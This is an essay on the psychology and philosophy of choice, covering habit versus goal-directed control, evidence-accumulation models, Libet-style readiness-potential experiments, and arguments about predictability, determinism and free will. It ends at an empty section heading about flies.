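In other models, the animal uses one method or the other. In Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, the animal works out an action's value only when that is worth the time. This thinking can help only if it might change which action looks best, so it is likely to help most when the animal is unsure of its stored values and they are close together. While it thinks, the animal misses reward it could have earned. If thinking takes two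 seconds and the animal has been earning 0.1 units of reward a second, it should think only when it expects to gain more than 0.2 units. After long practice on one lever, the animal becomes less uncertain and thinking is no longer worth the time. Rats in a maze behave roughly as this model predicts. Early in training they pause at a junction and look from one arm to the other, and with practice they do so much less.

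The model also explains how a sensible policy can go wrong. The animal uses only its stored values to estimate what it would gain by thinking. If the food has gone bad since the animal's last press, those values are out of date, so the animal sees no reason to think even though thinking would help.

Press rates alone cannot show whether a rat combines the computed and stored values on every press (sharing) or uses one at a time (switching). A rat that gives the computed value a weight of 0.6 on every press would average 0.4, and so would a rat that uses the computed value on 60% of occasions and the stored value on the rest. Each press is partly habitual in the first rat, while in the second each press is either habitual or goal-directed and only the average is in between.

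The same ambiguity affects a task often used to study people, which van Timmeren and Clark (2026) describe in *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* A player chooses between two boxes. The left box usually leads to a yellow pair of boxes and the right box to a green pair, but occasionally each leads to the other pair. The player then picks from that pair and may win. Suppose she chooses left, unexpectedly lands on green and wins. If she relied on stored values, she would credit the left box with the win and choose it again. If she kept the layout in mind, she would switch to the right box, because it usually leads to green. People usually show a mixture of the two patterns.

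### Trouble producing habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported that they had produced habits in volunteers by making them practise. Only 31 people took part. They pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

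De Wit and colleagues then failed five times to produce habits through longer training. In their first experiment, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to the wrists. A white shape on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, which the student could prevent by pressing the pedal on the same side within 750 milliseconds. One group practised each response twice and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would get no more shocks. Students who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. A version with loud noises instead of shocks also failed, as did a task with rewards. Thirty-three presses are very few compared with the thousands that go into an everyday habit, but two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment failed as well.

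Eva Pool's and Rani Gera's teams also tried to repeat Tricomi's result, and they too found that training for three days instead of one made no difference. But most people in both groups had hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill. The teams suggested that one day was already enough to form a habit, so two more days could add little.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the less surprising explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack, so continuing to press was a good way to get it. They knew that nobody would make them eat it straight away, and they could save it for later. Others may have stopped eating before they were full, or pressed because they were bored. The paper points to a similar experiment in which smokers kept working for cigarettes after smoking as much as they wanted, because they knew they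 would want another soon.

To test this explanation, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. 107 students pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth the same amount. After one or three days of training, a message told them that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. This time 71 students clearly cut back on that one, and most of the other 36 cut back less. Longer training did not make people less responsive. In the three-day group, 40 of 52 clearly cut back, compared with 31 of 55 in the one-day group, possibly because those with more practice understood the task better.

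The students who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued picture as more pleasant. In Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' reanalysis of data from Pool's and Gera's experiments, people whose liking for the snack had fallen least also changed their pressing least. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so weak devaluation probably accounts for only part of the persistence. The new study also changed both the reward and the way of devaluing it, and it had no comparison group that ate snacks. Even so, it gives us reason not to call someone's persistence a habit, or assume she could not help it, without knowing what she wanted at the time.

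### Less than a second to respond

Volunteers in these experiments could press at their own pace, so they may well have had habits and overridden them. Some researchers have therefore limited the time people have to respond. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and his colleagues taught people to respond to four stimuli, in one session or over four days, and then swapped the correct responses for two of them. People with four days' practice mistakenly gave the old responses more often than people with one session, but only when they had to respond roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared.

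Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, got a similar result without forcing anyone to hurry. Their volunteers moved a figure through a small cross-shaped maze, using a different key for each arm, for 200 or 600 trials. They then moved a differently coloured figure, for which two of the keys had swapped places. In the final test, the two figures alternated at random, and people had three seconds per trial to answer and, if they liked, correct themselves. In the main version, with 92 people, the longer-trained group showed a stronger tendency to press the old keys between about half a second and one and a half seconds into the trial. By the last second, the difference between the groups had mostly disappeared. Accuracy improved between first and last responses, so people were correcting many of their own mistakes.

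These two experiments suggest that a habitual response can be ready before a goal-directed one, but they don't show whether both can affect the same response. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that. In its experiment, 60 people had 600 milliseconds each time to press one of four keys to match a target on a screen. In alternate blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions, which people usually learn in such tasks without being aware of it. Sometimes two targets appeared together, one with an 80% chance of earning a point and the other with a 20% chance. Participants knew which positions were more likely to earn a point and were free to choose either target. The next step in the sequence sometimes matched the better target and sometimes the worse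 one.

People took the better target about 85% of the time overall. They did so more often when the sequence pointed to it and less often when the sequence pointed away from it. Wagner and colleagues described the simplest version of this with a weighted sum:

P(better target) = σ(θ<sub>Q</sub>ΔQ + θ<sub>R</sub>ΔR)

ΔQ is the difference between the learned values of the two targets. ΔR is the difference in how often the person has made each response after the same two previous presses. The θs are weights, and σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose the values contribute 2 to the total. Without the habit, the person takes the better target 88% of the time. She still usually takes it when the habit is included: 92% of the time if the habit adds 0.5 to the total, and 82% if it subtracts 0.5.

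In this model, a habit stores only a record of repetition, not a value, and the rule for updating Q belongs to the goal-directed system. Theorists therefore disagree about what a habit stores. On either view, devaluation does not change the habit, because spoiling the food changes neither a previously learned value nor a count of past presses.

Wagner and colleagues object to models in which both systems always compute their answers in parallel, because an animal that always does the slow calculation should gain no speed from its habits. But their own timings are evidence against the two systems simply taking turns, since a conflict between habit and goal should then not have slowed anyone down. People were about 17 milliseconds slower when the sequence conflicted with the better target than when it agreed, and about 3 milliseconds slower than when there was no sequence. For half the participants,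 there was substantial evidence that the habit's influence changed when it conflicted with the goal, although the models fitted the whole group almost equally well. So some people may adjust how much they let a habit guide them in little more than half a second.

### Automatic in which respect?

The experiments with keys also show that a habit can be automatic in some of Bargh's four respects and not in others. The four are awareness, intention, efficiency (needing little attention) and control. Someone who follows Wagner's hidden sequence is unaware of the pattern, but she intends to press the key and knows that she is pressing it. Someone who hits an old key in Oh and Collins's maze does not intend that response, but may notice it at once and correct it. Neither experiment measured how much attention the habit needed, and a fast habitual response can still demand attention.

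Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer argued in 2006 that each feature of automatic behaviour comes in degrees. A response is more efficient if doing something else at the same time disrupts it less. A person has more control over a response if she can still stop it at a later stage. She may be aware of the outline of a movement but not of how she makes it. Practice can change these features at different rates, so there may be no single answer to how automatic a response is.

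Insensitivity to devaluation is another feature, and it need not accompany the others. Giannone and colleagues distinguish habits, which concern what triggers an action, from skills such as cycling or playing an instrument, which concern how well someone performs it. A pianist may not think about her fingers, but she stops playing if a baby falls asleep next door. Her finger movements have become efficient, but whether she plays still depends on what she wants.

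### Two systems or one principle

*Dual-process theories* sort mental processes into two groups, one quick and undemanding, the other slower and more sensitive to circumstances. Psychologists variously call these automatic and controlled responses, habits and goal-directed actions, or "System 1" intuition and "System 2" reasoning. The best support for these theories comes from brain experiments in mice, where silencing one region weakened habit but left goal-directed lever pressing in place.

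Critics such as Melnikoff and Bargh deny that all fast processes form a single type. The psychologist Wim De Neys has found that people often detect a clash between a tempting answer and a better one without slow reflection. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that such quick detection might explain how their participants restrained a habit within 600 milliseconds. If so, a process can be fast and still respond to what the person is trying to do.

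Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, ask why a mind would have two processes in the first place. They start from a single aim, which is to earn reward while keeping one's behaviour easy to describe. A *policy* is a rule that says how likely each action is in each situation. Their simulated agent has a simple default policy and a more flexible control policy that decides what it actually does. The agent tries to maximise:

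expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default + departure of the control policy from the default)

The number λ sets how much simplicity matters. The first penalty keeps the default simple, and the second discourages departures from it. Both are measured in bits, the units of information. Suppose a lever no longer delivers a reward and the agent should press it only 5% of the time. If its default is to press half the time, the second penalty is about 0.7 bits. If long training has raised the default to 95%, the penalty is about 3.8 bits. An agent should therefore stop less readily the more it has practised.

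In the simulations, agents trained for longer took longer to stop pressing when reward no longer depended on it, and removing the default policy reduced this effect. Other agents learned to travel to whichever of two goals a cue indicated. Without the control policy, they ignored the cue and always went to the goal that had been more common in training. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain similarly drift towards familiar places.

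The model by Moskovitz and colleagues is only partly a single-system alternative to dual-process theory, though it is sometimes taken as one. One aim governs the whole agent, but the programmers gave it two networks that do different jobs. In the task with the boxes, the networks divided neatly into a habitual one and a planning one only under carefully chosen settings. Across many other settings, Moskovitz and colleagues found intermediate patterns, and either network could show either kind of behaviour. The simulations show that one aim could produce the familiar results, but they don't establish that brains pursue it.

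The number of systems behind habit and goal-directed action does not settle whether they differ in kind. Two separate systems can produce results that vary by degree, as a hot tap and a cold tap can fill a basin with water at any temperature in between. A single mechanism can also produce sharply different results, as a freezer does when it turns water into ice. To find out whether a particular action is partly habitual, we have to know what influenced it.

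### The practised foot

We could apply a devaluation test to the driver whose foot goes to the brake when a child runs out. We would make stopping a bad idea, perhaps by having a lorry close behind her, and see whether she still braked. Everyday driving provides rougher tests. Many drivers press the floor when they are passengers and the car ahead slows, though they know there is no pedal there. Similarly, a driver who pumps her antilock brakes is doing what used to work. Giannone and colleagues mention the difficulties people have switching between manual and automatic cars.

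The same movement can be a habit on one journey and a choice on another. When a practised driver has only half a second to brake for a child, her braking is probably largely habitual. Her foot would probably have moved even if stopping had been a mistake. If so, she did not choose braking over an alternative, although it is what she would have chosen. If she sees the child from further off, she may check the mirror and brake gently, and what she does then depends much more on what she wants.

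Her quick braking is not fully programmed either, because, like the pumping, it is a habit she built herself and could retrain. It may also have two parts. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite work by Yue Du and Adrian Haith suggesting that preparing a particular response becomes habitual more readily than starting it. If that is true of feet as well as fingers, habit may bring her foot to the brake before she has thought about anything, and she may still press it because she wants to stop.

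## Deliberate choice and what the brain does before it

A driver who sees the child from far enough away can think about the ditch and the lorry before she acts. *Deliberation* means comparing alternatives and the reasons for them before acting. A hungry rat pressing a lever has to expect food and want it, but the driver also has to keep two courses of action in mind when she can take only one, and compare harms as different as her own broken arm and a child's death. She then forms an intention, and people need not act on an intention at once. Someone who decides on Sunday to turn down a job may not write the letter until Tuesday, and can change her mind in the meantime.

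In *The neural antecedents to voluntary action*, Nachev and Hacker (2015) call the ability both to do something and to refrain from it *two-way control*, and they treat it as the most important criterion of voluntary action. They doubt that neuroscientists can explain people's reasons the way neuroscientists explain thirst. The concentration of someone's blood may cause her to drink. But she may also take the 4.15 train to Cambridge instead of the 5.15 to avoid the rush hour, and Nachev and Hacker find it hard to see how a causal account could include that goal. Psychologists do have a simple model of how a comparison could lead to a movement, though it leaves out much of what people do when they deliberate.

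### Adding up to a threshold

In an *evidence-accumulation model*, each option has a running total, and the person takes the option whose total reaches a threshold first. One common version updates each total x in small steps of time Δt:

x ← x + (I − kx)Δt + cε√Δt

The *drift* I is a steady input in favour of the option. The *leak* k removes a share of the total, so old input fades. The last term is the *noise*, in which ε is a new random number at each step, as likely to be negative as positive, and c sets the size of its effect.

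Suppose someone is choosing between a well-paid job in another city and a duller one near her parents. The drift towards each job represents how strongly her reasons favour it. The noise represents whatever else sways her, such as random variation in the firing of nerve cells and perhaps which consideration happens to come to mind. The threshold is how much support an option needs before she chooses it. If she is in a hurry she can lower it, at the risk of taking the worse job.

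Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, fitted such a model to people who chose which of two charities would receive $1,000. When someone clearly preferred one charity, its drift was 0.23 and the other's was 0.06, with a leak of 0.52 and a threshold of 0.3. Without noise, the preferred charity's total would rise toward 0.23/0.52, or about 0.44, and pass the threshold after about 2.2 seconds. The other total would level off at about 0.12, below the threshold. People with a clear preference took 2.13 seconds on average and picked the charity they had rated higher 99% of the time. When they liked the two charities about equally, they took 2.52 seconds and followed their ratings 83% of the time. Both times include some reading.

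A build-up in brain activity to a threshold does not show that someone is choosing. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, recorded brain activity while 49 adults looked at pictures of balloons. Some balloons had two colours, and people chose whichever they liked. Others had one colour, which people only had to register. Either way, they pressed the same key as soon as they had decided. Two signals, one linked to forming a decision and the other to preparing a movement, rose to a fixed level before each press, and rose more steeply when people responded quickly. Neither signal differed reliably between free and forced choices.

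Choosing a balloon's colour involves little deliberation, so the result does not mean that the brain handles the choice of a career in the same way. It does suggest looking for choice in what produces the drift. If the woman with the two job offers stopped caring about money, the drift towards the well-paid job would fall, whereas the colour of a plain balloon supplies the same evidence whatever she cares about.

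The model also assumes that the options are already there. A race between two totals leaves out how she might think of a third option, such as asking the firm in the other city to let her work from her parents' town.

### Libet's clock

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and his colleagues reported an experiment that many people took to show that the brain decides before the person does. The participants watched a pointer going round a clock face and moved a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they said where the pointer had been when they first became aware of the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of negative voltage over the middle of the head that precedes voluntary movements. This signal is so weak that researchers usually align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them.

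People reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the movement. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the urge, so it began roughly 550 milliseconds before the movement. Libet inferred that the brain starts a voluntary act unconsciously. He still gave consciousness a role, because he thought people could veto the movement after becoming aware of the urge.

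His inference assumes that the start of the readiness potential marks a decision and that the clock shows when the conscious decision occurs. To extend it to decisions about bribes and jobs, we must also assume that people make important decisions the same way they decide to flick a wrist.

The clock does not reliably show when an intention begins. In another method, experimenters interrupt people at random and ask whether they are already preparing to move. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, note that this usually puts the intention one to two seconds before the movement, possibly earlier than Libet's readiness potential. They don't trust that figure either, since people need time to check their own state and the interruption may disturb it. Estimates that differ by a second or more make it hard to be confident that the brain signal came first.

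Before any recording began, Libet's participants had also agreed to move. *The performance of mind* argues that their conscious decision therefore came before the readiness potential, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. Like the people in Hommel's "prepared reflex", they had set themselves a task and then let the response follow automatically. The earlier decision explains why they moved at all, but not why they moved when they did.

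### A rise without a decision

To explain the timing, Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed in 2012 that activity in the brain's movement areas rises and falls at random, and that a person with no reason to prefer one moment to another moves when the activity crosses a threshold.

The readiness potential would then come partly from the way researchers calculate it. Suppose a river's level wanders up and down, and the river sometimes floods a road. If we average the water levels recorded in the hour before each of a hundred floods, we will see a smooth rise, even though nothing an hour earlier made any of the floods inevitable. The average leaves out all the times when the water rose and fell back. In the same way, if brain activity varies slowly, researchers who average only the seconds before movements will find a rise.

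In the version that Gavenas and colleagues use, the drift is 0.11, the leak is 0.5, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.298. Without noise, the total would settle at 0.11/0.5 = 0.22, below the threshold, and the person would never move. Noise typically moves the total about 0.1 above or below that level, so the total eventually crosses the threshold. The crossing is the best candidate in this model for the decision to move now. It comes shortly before the movement and may be close to the time when people report an urge.

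If the readiness potential is only noise, similar rises should often occur without a movement. Schurger and three colleagues searched for them in 2019 and found no convincing examples except just before actions, which fits the older view better. The neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic (2019) was not fully persuaded in *The Ghost of Libet Returns*. The team looked for stretches of recording that matched the average readiness potential, but the signal is so weak that even real readiness potentials matched it only slightly better than other stretches did.

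In a 2025 test, Gavenas and colleagues asked 24 students to press a key whenever they felt like it after about three seconds, but to hold still if they heard a tone, which came at random. The students then said whether they had been preparing to move when it sounded. Among the 20 whose brain data the researchers analysed, the activity before the tone was the same whether they said yes or no, but it differed when the tone came too late for them to stop. The activity did differ between yes and no answers in simulations that assumed the readiness potential began with an unconscious decision and that people reported whether that decision had occurred.

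The result counts against the simple account in which a decision starts the readiness potential and people can then report it. It is weaker evidence for the explanation based on random noise. The simulation that fitted best combined random accumulation with reports based on what the activity did just *after* the tone. But Gavenas and colleagues also found that all the models they tried could produce the same result if people's reports had nothing to do with the readiness potential. A different brain rhythm, over the area that controls the hand, did vary with what people reported.

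The readiness potential also appears to carry information. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to press buttons at their own pace and varied how predictable the resulting sensation was. They concluded that the signal reflects what people expect the press to produce. Random fluctuations alone would not reflect these expectations, though they could still influence when a person moves.

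### Picking a tin and choosing a charity

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *picking* from *choosing* in 1977. A shopper who wants tomato soup and takes one of several identical tins picks it, because she has no reason to prefer it to the others. If she takes tomato rather than mushroom because she likes it better, she chooses. Picking usually takes place within a choice, as when she chooses to buy tomato soup and then has to pick a tin.

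Libet's participants chose to take part and to move at some point, but they only picked the moment, with no reason to prefer one to another. Frith describes them as selecting at random from a range of time intervals. If noise settled the moment, it did for them what a coin toss might do for the shopper. *Libet and Free Will Revisited* (2019), another post by Neuroskeptic, objects that a decision driven by unnoticed noise is no freer than one the brain has already made. That is right about the moment, but the noise served the participants' aim of moving at some point, just as a coin toss would let a shopper with no reason to prefer one tin still buy soup.

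Maoz and colleagues compared the two kinds of decision. The 18 people whose recordings they analysed had first rated 50 causes. In some blocks of trials, they chose which of two charities would get $1,000. In others, both charities got $500 whichever key they pressed, so they only had to pick a key. The displays and hand movements were the same in both. People's choices matched their earlier ratings 91% of the time when the money depended on their decision, compared with 52% when it did not.

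A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary presses, but not before the choices that mattered. In 14 of the 18 people, the voltage fell reliably during the last second before an arbitrary press, but in only 5 before a consequential one. Consequential choices took more than twice as long, so Maoz and colleagues also compared each person's quicker consequential choices with their slower arbitrary ones, and the difference in readiness potential remained. A separate signal that reflects the preparation of one hand rather than the other looked the same in both conditions. One of their main analyses was inconclusive about whether the readiness potential before consequential choices was absent or merely small. In their model, the two options in an easy arbitrary trial had nearly equal drifts, 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise was almost three times as large as in an easy consequential trial,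 so the noise largely determined which key a person pressed.

A later experiment, co-authored by Maoz, gave a result that is hard to reconcile with this. In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), 50 people made choices that earned money or choices that earned nothing. The readiness potential was stronger before the rewarded choices. People also felt that those choices were more voluntary and put more effort into them, and the extra effort might have enlarged the signal. Whether the deliberation was easy or hard made no clear difference. Pech and colleagues conclude that an action is more voluntary because it serves a meaningful goal, not because complicated deliberation came before it.

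The claim that the readiness potential disappears when decisions matter is therefore a risky defence of free choice. Fong and colleagues describe a model that would allow the signal both when people pick and when they choose. In that model, a single accumulator takes in mostly noise during picking, and mostly the person's preferences and goals during choosing. A rise before a rewarded choice could then be the person's reasons building up, which would be compatible with her having chosen.

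Maoz and colleagues point out that some brain activity must come before a considered choice, unless the mind works without the brain. Extending Libet's conclusion to an official's refusal of a bribe would require showing that the early activity determines the decision independently of the official's reasons. Libet's experiment could not show this, because his participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another.

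### Too late to stop

Libet thought that people could veto a movement at the last moment, and in 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and his colleagues used a game to test how late that moment is. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes how players waited about two seconds after a green light came on, then pressed a button on the floor with one foot whenever they wanted. They earned points if they pressed before a red stop light came on. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers then trained a computer on the players' brain recordings to detect a readiness potential and turn on the red light in response.

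Players could cancel the press even after the readiness potential had started, as long as the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement. If the light came after this *point of no return*, they moved anyway. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* adds that the point probably varies from one trial to the next. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reports that people can sometimes halt a movement even after the muscles have begun to respond, if the muscle activity has not passed a certain level. Whether someone can still stop may therefore depend on how far the movement has progressed rather than on a fixed number of milliseconds.

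So the start of the readiness potential does not commit anyone to moving. The experiment shows that the players' movements, unlike a startle, could still be stopped for a reason until very late. It does not show that a conscious will steps in from outside the brain, since a red light prompted the players to stop and brain activity presumably preceded the stopping too.

Someone can also lack this ability without anyone noticing. Nachev and Hacker imagine a "contingent automaton", an addict who cannot resist a drug under certain hidden conditions but can otherwise choose whether to take it. The sight of a glass of wine might be irresistible only if he had come across some other reminder earlier that day. Both he and onlookers would think he sometimes gives in to temptation and sometimes resists it. To find out whether he could have refrained on a particular evening, we would have to recreate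 that evening's conditions, which we may not know.

### Guiding a movement

Many philosophers hold that a movement is an action if the right beliefs, desires or intentions caused it. Bonicalzi and Haggard illustrate a difficulty for this view with the example of Bill, who hides in a tree, intending to shoot Joe. The thought of killing makes Bill so nervous that he trembles, falls out of the tree and shoots Joe by accident. Bill's intention caused the shooting, but he did not shoot Joe intentionally.

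Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that a movement is an action if it is under the agent's guidance while it happens, whatever came before it. For example, a driver coasting downhill may do nothing if he is happy with the car's speed and direction. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready to brake or steer if necessary, whereas Bill has no such control over his fall.

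This account makes the start of a movement less important than Libet's experiment suggests. A participant who doesn't know what set off the flick of her wrist may still guide it, and in the stopping game the players' readiness to respond to the red light was part of their guidance. The account also covers much that nobody would call a choice. Frankfurt thought that a spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy moves them with strings. A practised driver guides her car while thinking about dinner, but she chooses a route only if her reasons also affect which way she goes.

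Bonicalzi and Haggard object to a similar view held by Yair Levy, who says that intentional actions are movements we can continue or stop at will. They agree that stopping matters but say it does not explain where the control comes from. Frankfurt has a version of the same problem, because he needs to explain when guidance by a mechanism in a person's body counts as guidance by the person. For example, a mechanism adjusts her pupils to the light, but she does not guide them.

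### Choosing without a conscious moment

If choice required a conscious decision just before the movement, many considered choices would not count as choices. A woman may spend a week thinking about a job in another city and then notice that she has been planning where to live there. She never announced a decision to herself. But she still chose the job if her reasons led her to that plan and she would have planned to stay had her father been ill.

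Being conscious of deciding is not enough either. A manager may be aware of choosing one of two applicants and sincerely believe that she prefers his experience. But if his accent made the difference, and she would have found some other merit in him had he been less experienced, she did not choose him for the reason she gives. She did select him, but her conscious thoughts about experience are a poor guide to how she did it.

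Conscious thought may still be important earlier on. Maoz and colleagues say their experiment does not show that consciousness plays a larger role in consequential decisions than in arbitrary ones. Frith argues that consciousness affects what people do, because imagining that they will regret a choice can lead them to change it. Someone who pictures herself alone in the other city next winter may turn the job down for that reason, even if she can't say when she decided.

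## Whether a predictable response can be a choice

When the woman turns down the job in the other city, her sister may not be surprised, having said a month ago that she would stay. Some people would conclude that the woman never really chose, and only did what she was always going to do. Their argument runs:

1. Her sister could predict that she would stay.
2. So she could not have done anything else.
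3. So she did not choose to stay.

The second line does not follow from the first. Her sister could know what she would do even if she had an alternative, just as I can know that a friend will be at home tonight without anyone having locked him in. The argument needs the unstated premise that a forecast of someone's behaviour can be reliable only if something other than her own weighing of the options determines what she does. That is true of some forecasts, but the sister made hers by thinking about what the woman cares about.

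An incompatibilist might defend the second line differently, by saying that reliable prediction is a sign of determinism, and that nobody can do otherwise in a deterministic world. That argument depends on determinism, and the forecast is only evidence for it. The evidence is poor, since a sister's predictions are sometimes wrong.

### Three ways to make a forecast

A doctor can predict that a tap on the knee will make the leg kick without knowing anything about what the patient wants. Some predators rely on similar predictions, made from the stimulus alone, to catch prey. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) describes how many fish bend into a C shape and dart away when they feel a sudden change of pressure on one side. The tentacled snake triggers this escape with a part of its body further back, and the fish darts into its mouth. People who collect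 earthworms for bait use wooden poles and metal rods to imitate the sound of a digging mole, and the worms crawl to the surface. These animals respond predictably even when the response is disastrous for them, which is a good reason to call it programmed.

Friends and relatives usually predict what a person will do from the person's character and reasons. The physicist Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, recalls lunches with his wife at a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. If a doctor had told him to give up chillies, her prediction would presumably have changed, and so would his order. If he would have ordered the same plate even after losing his taste for it, the order was a habit, and a stranger who knew his past orders could have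 predicted it as well as his wife could.

A forecaster can also predict a choice from the brain itself, by scanning it or running a copy of it. A scanner that detects the brain preparing to move the left hand can predict a key press without any information about why the person is pressing. But people can base a decision on anything they like, as the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, including whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. To predict all such decisions reliably, a machine would have to simulate the person in so much detail that the simulation would amount to a second copy of her. The copy would reach its forecast by going through her reasons, so the forecast would be poor evidence that her reasons made no difference.

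Such a machine still troubles Aaronson. If it existed and Alice could check its forecasts afterwards, he finds it hard to see why anyone would continue to say that she had free will, since we would fully understand why she acts as she does. But we might find that she acts as she does largely because of her reasons. The machine would be alarming for a different reason, which is that its owner could try out offers on the copy until he found one that Alice would accept, giving him something like the snake's power over the fish.

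### Predicting people because they choose

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that an action can be both predictable and free. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, he denies that liberty means that people's actions have little connection with their motives. He describes a prisoner who sees that he cannot escape because the gaoler is as immovable as the walls, and who would rather work on the stone and iron than on the gaoler's character. The prisoner can predict the gaoler as confidently as the wall, but only the gaoler stands firm because of what he wants or fears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will*, Hume took liberty to be a power to act or not to act as one's will determines, which everyone who is not in chains has.

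Hume also wrote that the same motives always produce the same actions. This is doubtful when a shopper takes one of several identical tins of soup, but his case against the argument from prediction needs only a fairly regular connection between what people want and what they do.

Hobart (1934), in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, went further and argued that free will implies determinism. Hobart was the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he reasoned that a movement of my body counts as my action only if something in my psychology caused it, so an uncaused movement cannot be my action. Sider's handout *Hobart's Soft Determinism* quotes a second argument. When we reproach ourselves with "How thoughtless!", we attribute a bad character to ourselves at the time of the act. The reproach would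 be misplaced if the act had nothing to do with how thoughtful we were.

Hobart's reasoning shows that a choice must have some causal connection with the person who makes it, but not that the connection must hold without exception. The woman's concern for her parents could make her very likely to stay without guaranteeing it, and staying would still be her doing.

Harry Frankfurt described the extreme case in his 1982 essay *The Importance of What We Care About*. Martin Luther, the sixteenth-century reformer, is supposed to have told the authorities who wanted him to take back his writings, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He knew what would satisfy them and was physically able to say it. Frankfurt used the term *volitional necessity* for cases like this, in which a person cares about something so much that he cannot bring himself to act against it and does not want to be able to. An addict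 may also be unable to refuse the drug, but if he hates his craving, he experiences it as a force working against him.

Even if recanting was unthinkable for Luther, his refusal was a choice by the definition in the first section, which requires selecting one course over another in light of what one values. He asked for a day to consider his answer, then said he would recant if someone convinced him from scripture or by plain reason. His refusal therefore depended on his reasons, and anyone who knew those reasons could have predicted it. If a real choice requires a live chance of doing the opposite with the same reasons, he made no choice that day. But that requirement also implies that the more deeply a person is convinced, the less she chooses, and that a half-hearted refusal of a bribe is more of a choice than a wholehearted one.

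### A clerk and a coin

Information theorists measure unpredictability by *entropy*. If a response can take several forms, each with probability p, then its entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p

Suppose that customers in a shop sometimes overpay by mistake. One assistant tosses a coin each time and returns the excess if it lands heads. The entropy of his response is −(0.5 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.5 + 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.5) = 1 bit, the maximum for two options. A clerk at the next till returns the excess 99 times in 100. The entropy of her response is about 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bits, so she is far more predictable than he is.

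If a customer says, "Keep it," the clerk keeps the money. The assistant still tosses his coin, and half the time he insists on giving the money to someone who has just refused it. So the clerk is more predictable, but only his behaviour depends on what the customer wants.

People who respond to reasons are easiest to predict for those who know the reasons, as the same formula can show. Suppose that one customer in ten says "keep it", and that the clerk then keeps the money 99 times in 100. Someone watching through the window who can't hear the customers will see her return the money about 89% of the time, an entropy of 0.49 bits. For someone who can hear them, the entropy is still 0.08 bits. Hearing the customers therefore removes 0.41 bits of uncertainty about the clerk and none about the assistant.

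These figures still do not prove that the clerk chooses, because an automatic till with a "keep it" button could produce the same ones. To tell the clerk from the till, we would have to vary the reasons in ways that the till's designers had not provided for. For example, a confused old man might hand over a £50 note for a newspaper and say "keep it". The till would keep the £49 change, but the clerk, if she cares about treating people fairly, would run after him to return it.

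An agent's behaviour can therefore be highly predictable whether or not the agent chooses it. A forecast counts against choice when it would have stayed right however the agent's reasons had changed, as in the case of the snake and the fish. The clerk's regularity is good evidence that she has a stable character, which gives customers good reason to want her at the till.

### Why chance adds no control

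Being unpredictable may not make an act any more of a choice. Suppose the clerk owes rent, a customer has left £20 too much on the counter, and she thinks about keeping it. Suppose too that nothing determines what she will do, so if we could replay the moment a hundred times, she would return the money in 99 replays and keep it in one. Her thoughts, wishes and values are the same in every replay up to the instant of decision, so nothing about her explains why she kept the money in that one replay instead of returning it. Her keeping it looks like bad luck. Philosophers call this the *luck objection* to the idea that choice requires indeterminism.

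Making her less predictable would not give her more control. If she made the same choice in only fifty of a hundred replays, she would have no more control than the assistant with the coin. Hobart compared an undetermined act to a man's legs suddenly carrying him somewhere he did not want to go. Aaronson imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atomic nuclei. If someone replaced the nuclei with a program that used a fixed rule to produce numbers that looked just as random, nobody would say the robot had lost its free will.

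Despite the luck objection, chance need not destroy a choice. In the 99 replays where the clerk returns the money, she does so for her reasons, even though she could have slipped. It is hard to see how chance could create a choice, though indeterminists about freedom try to give it a better role. Chance can also be useful when reasons do not favour one option, as with the tins of soup.

### Flies that vary their own behaviour

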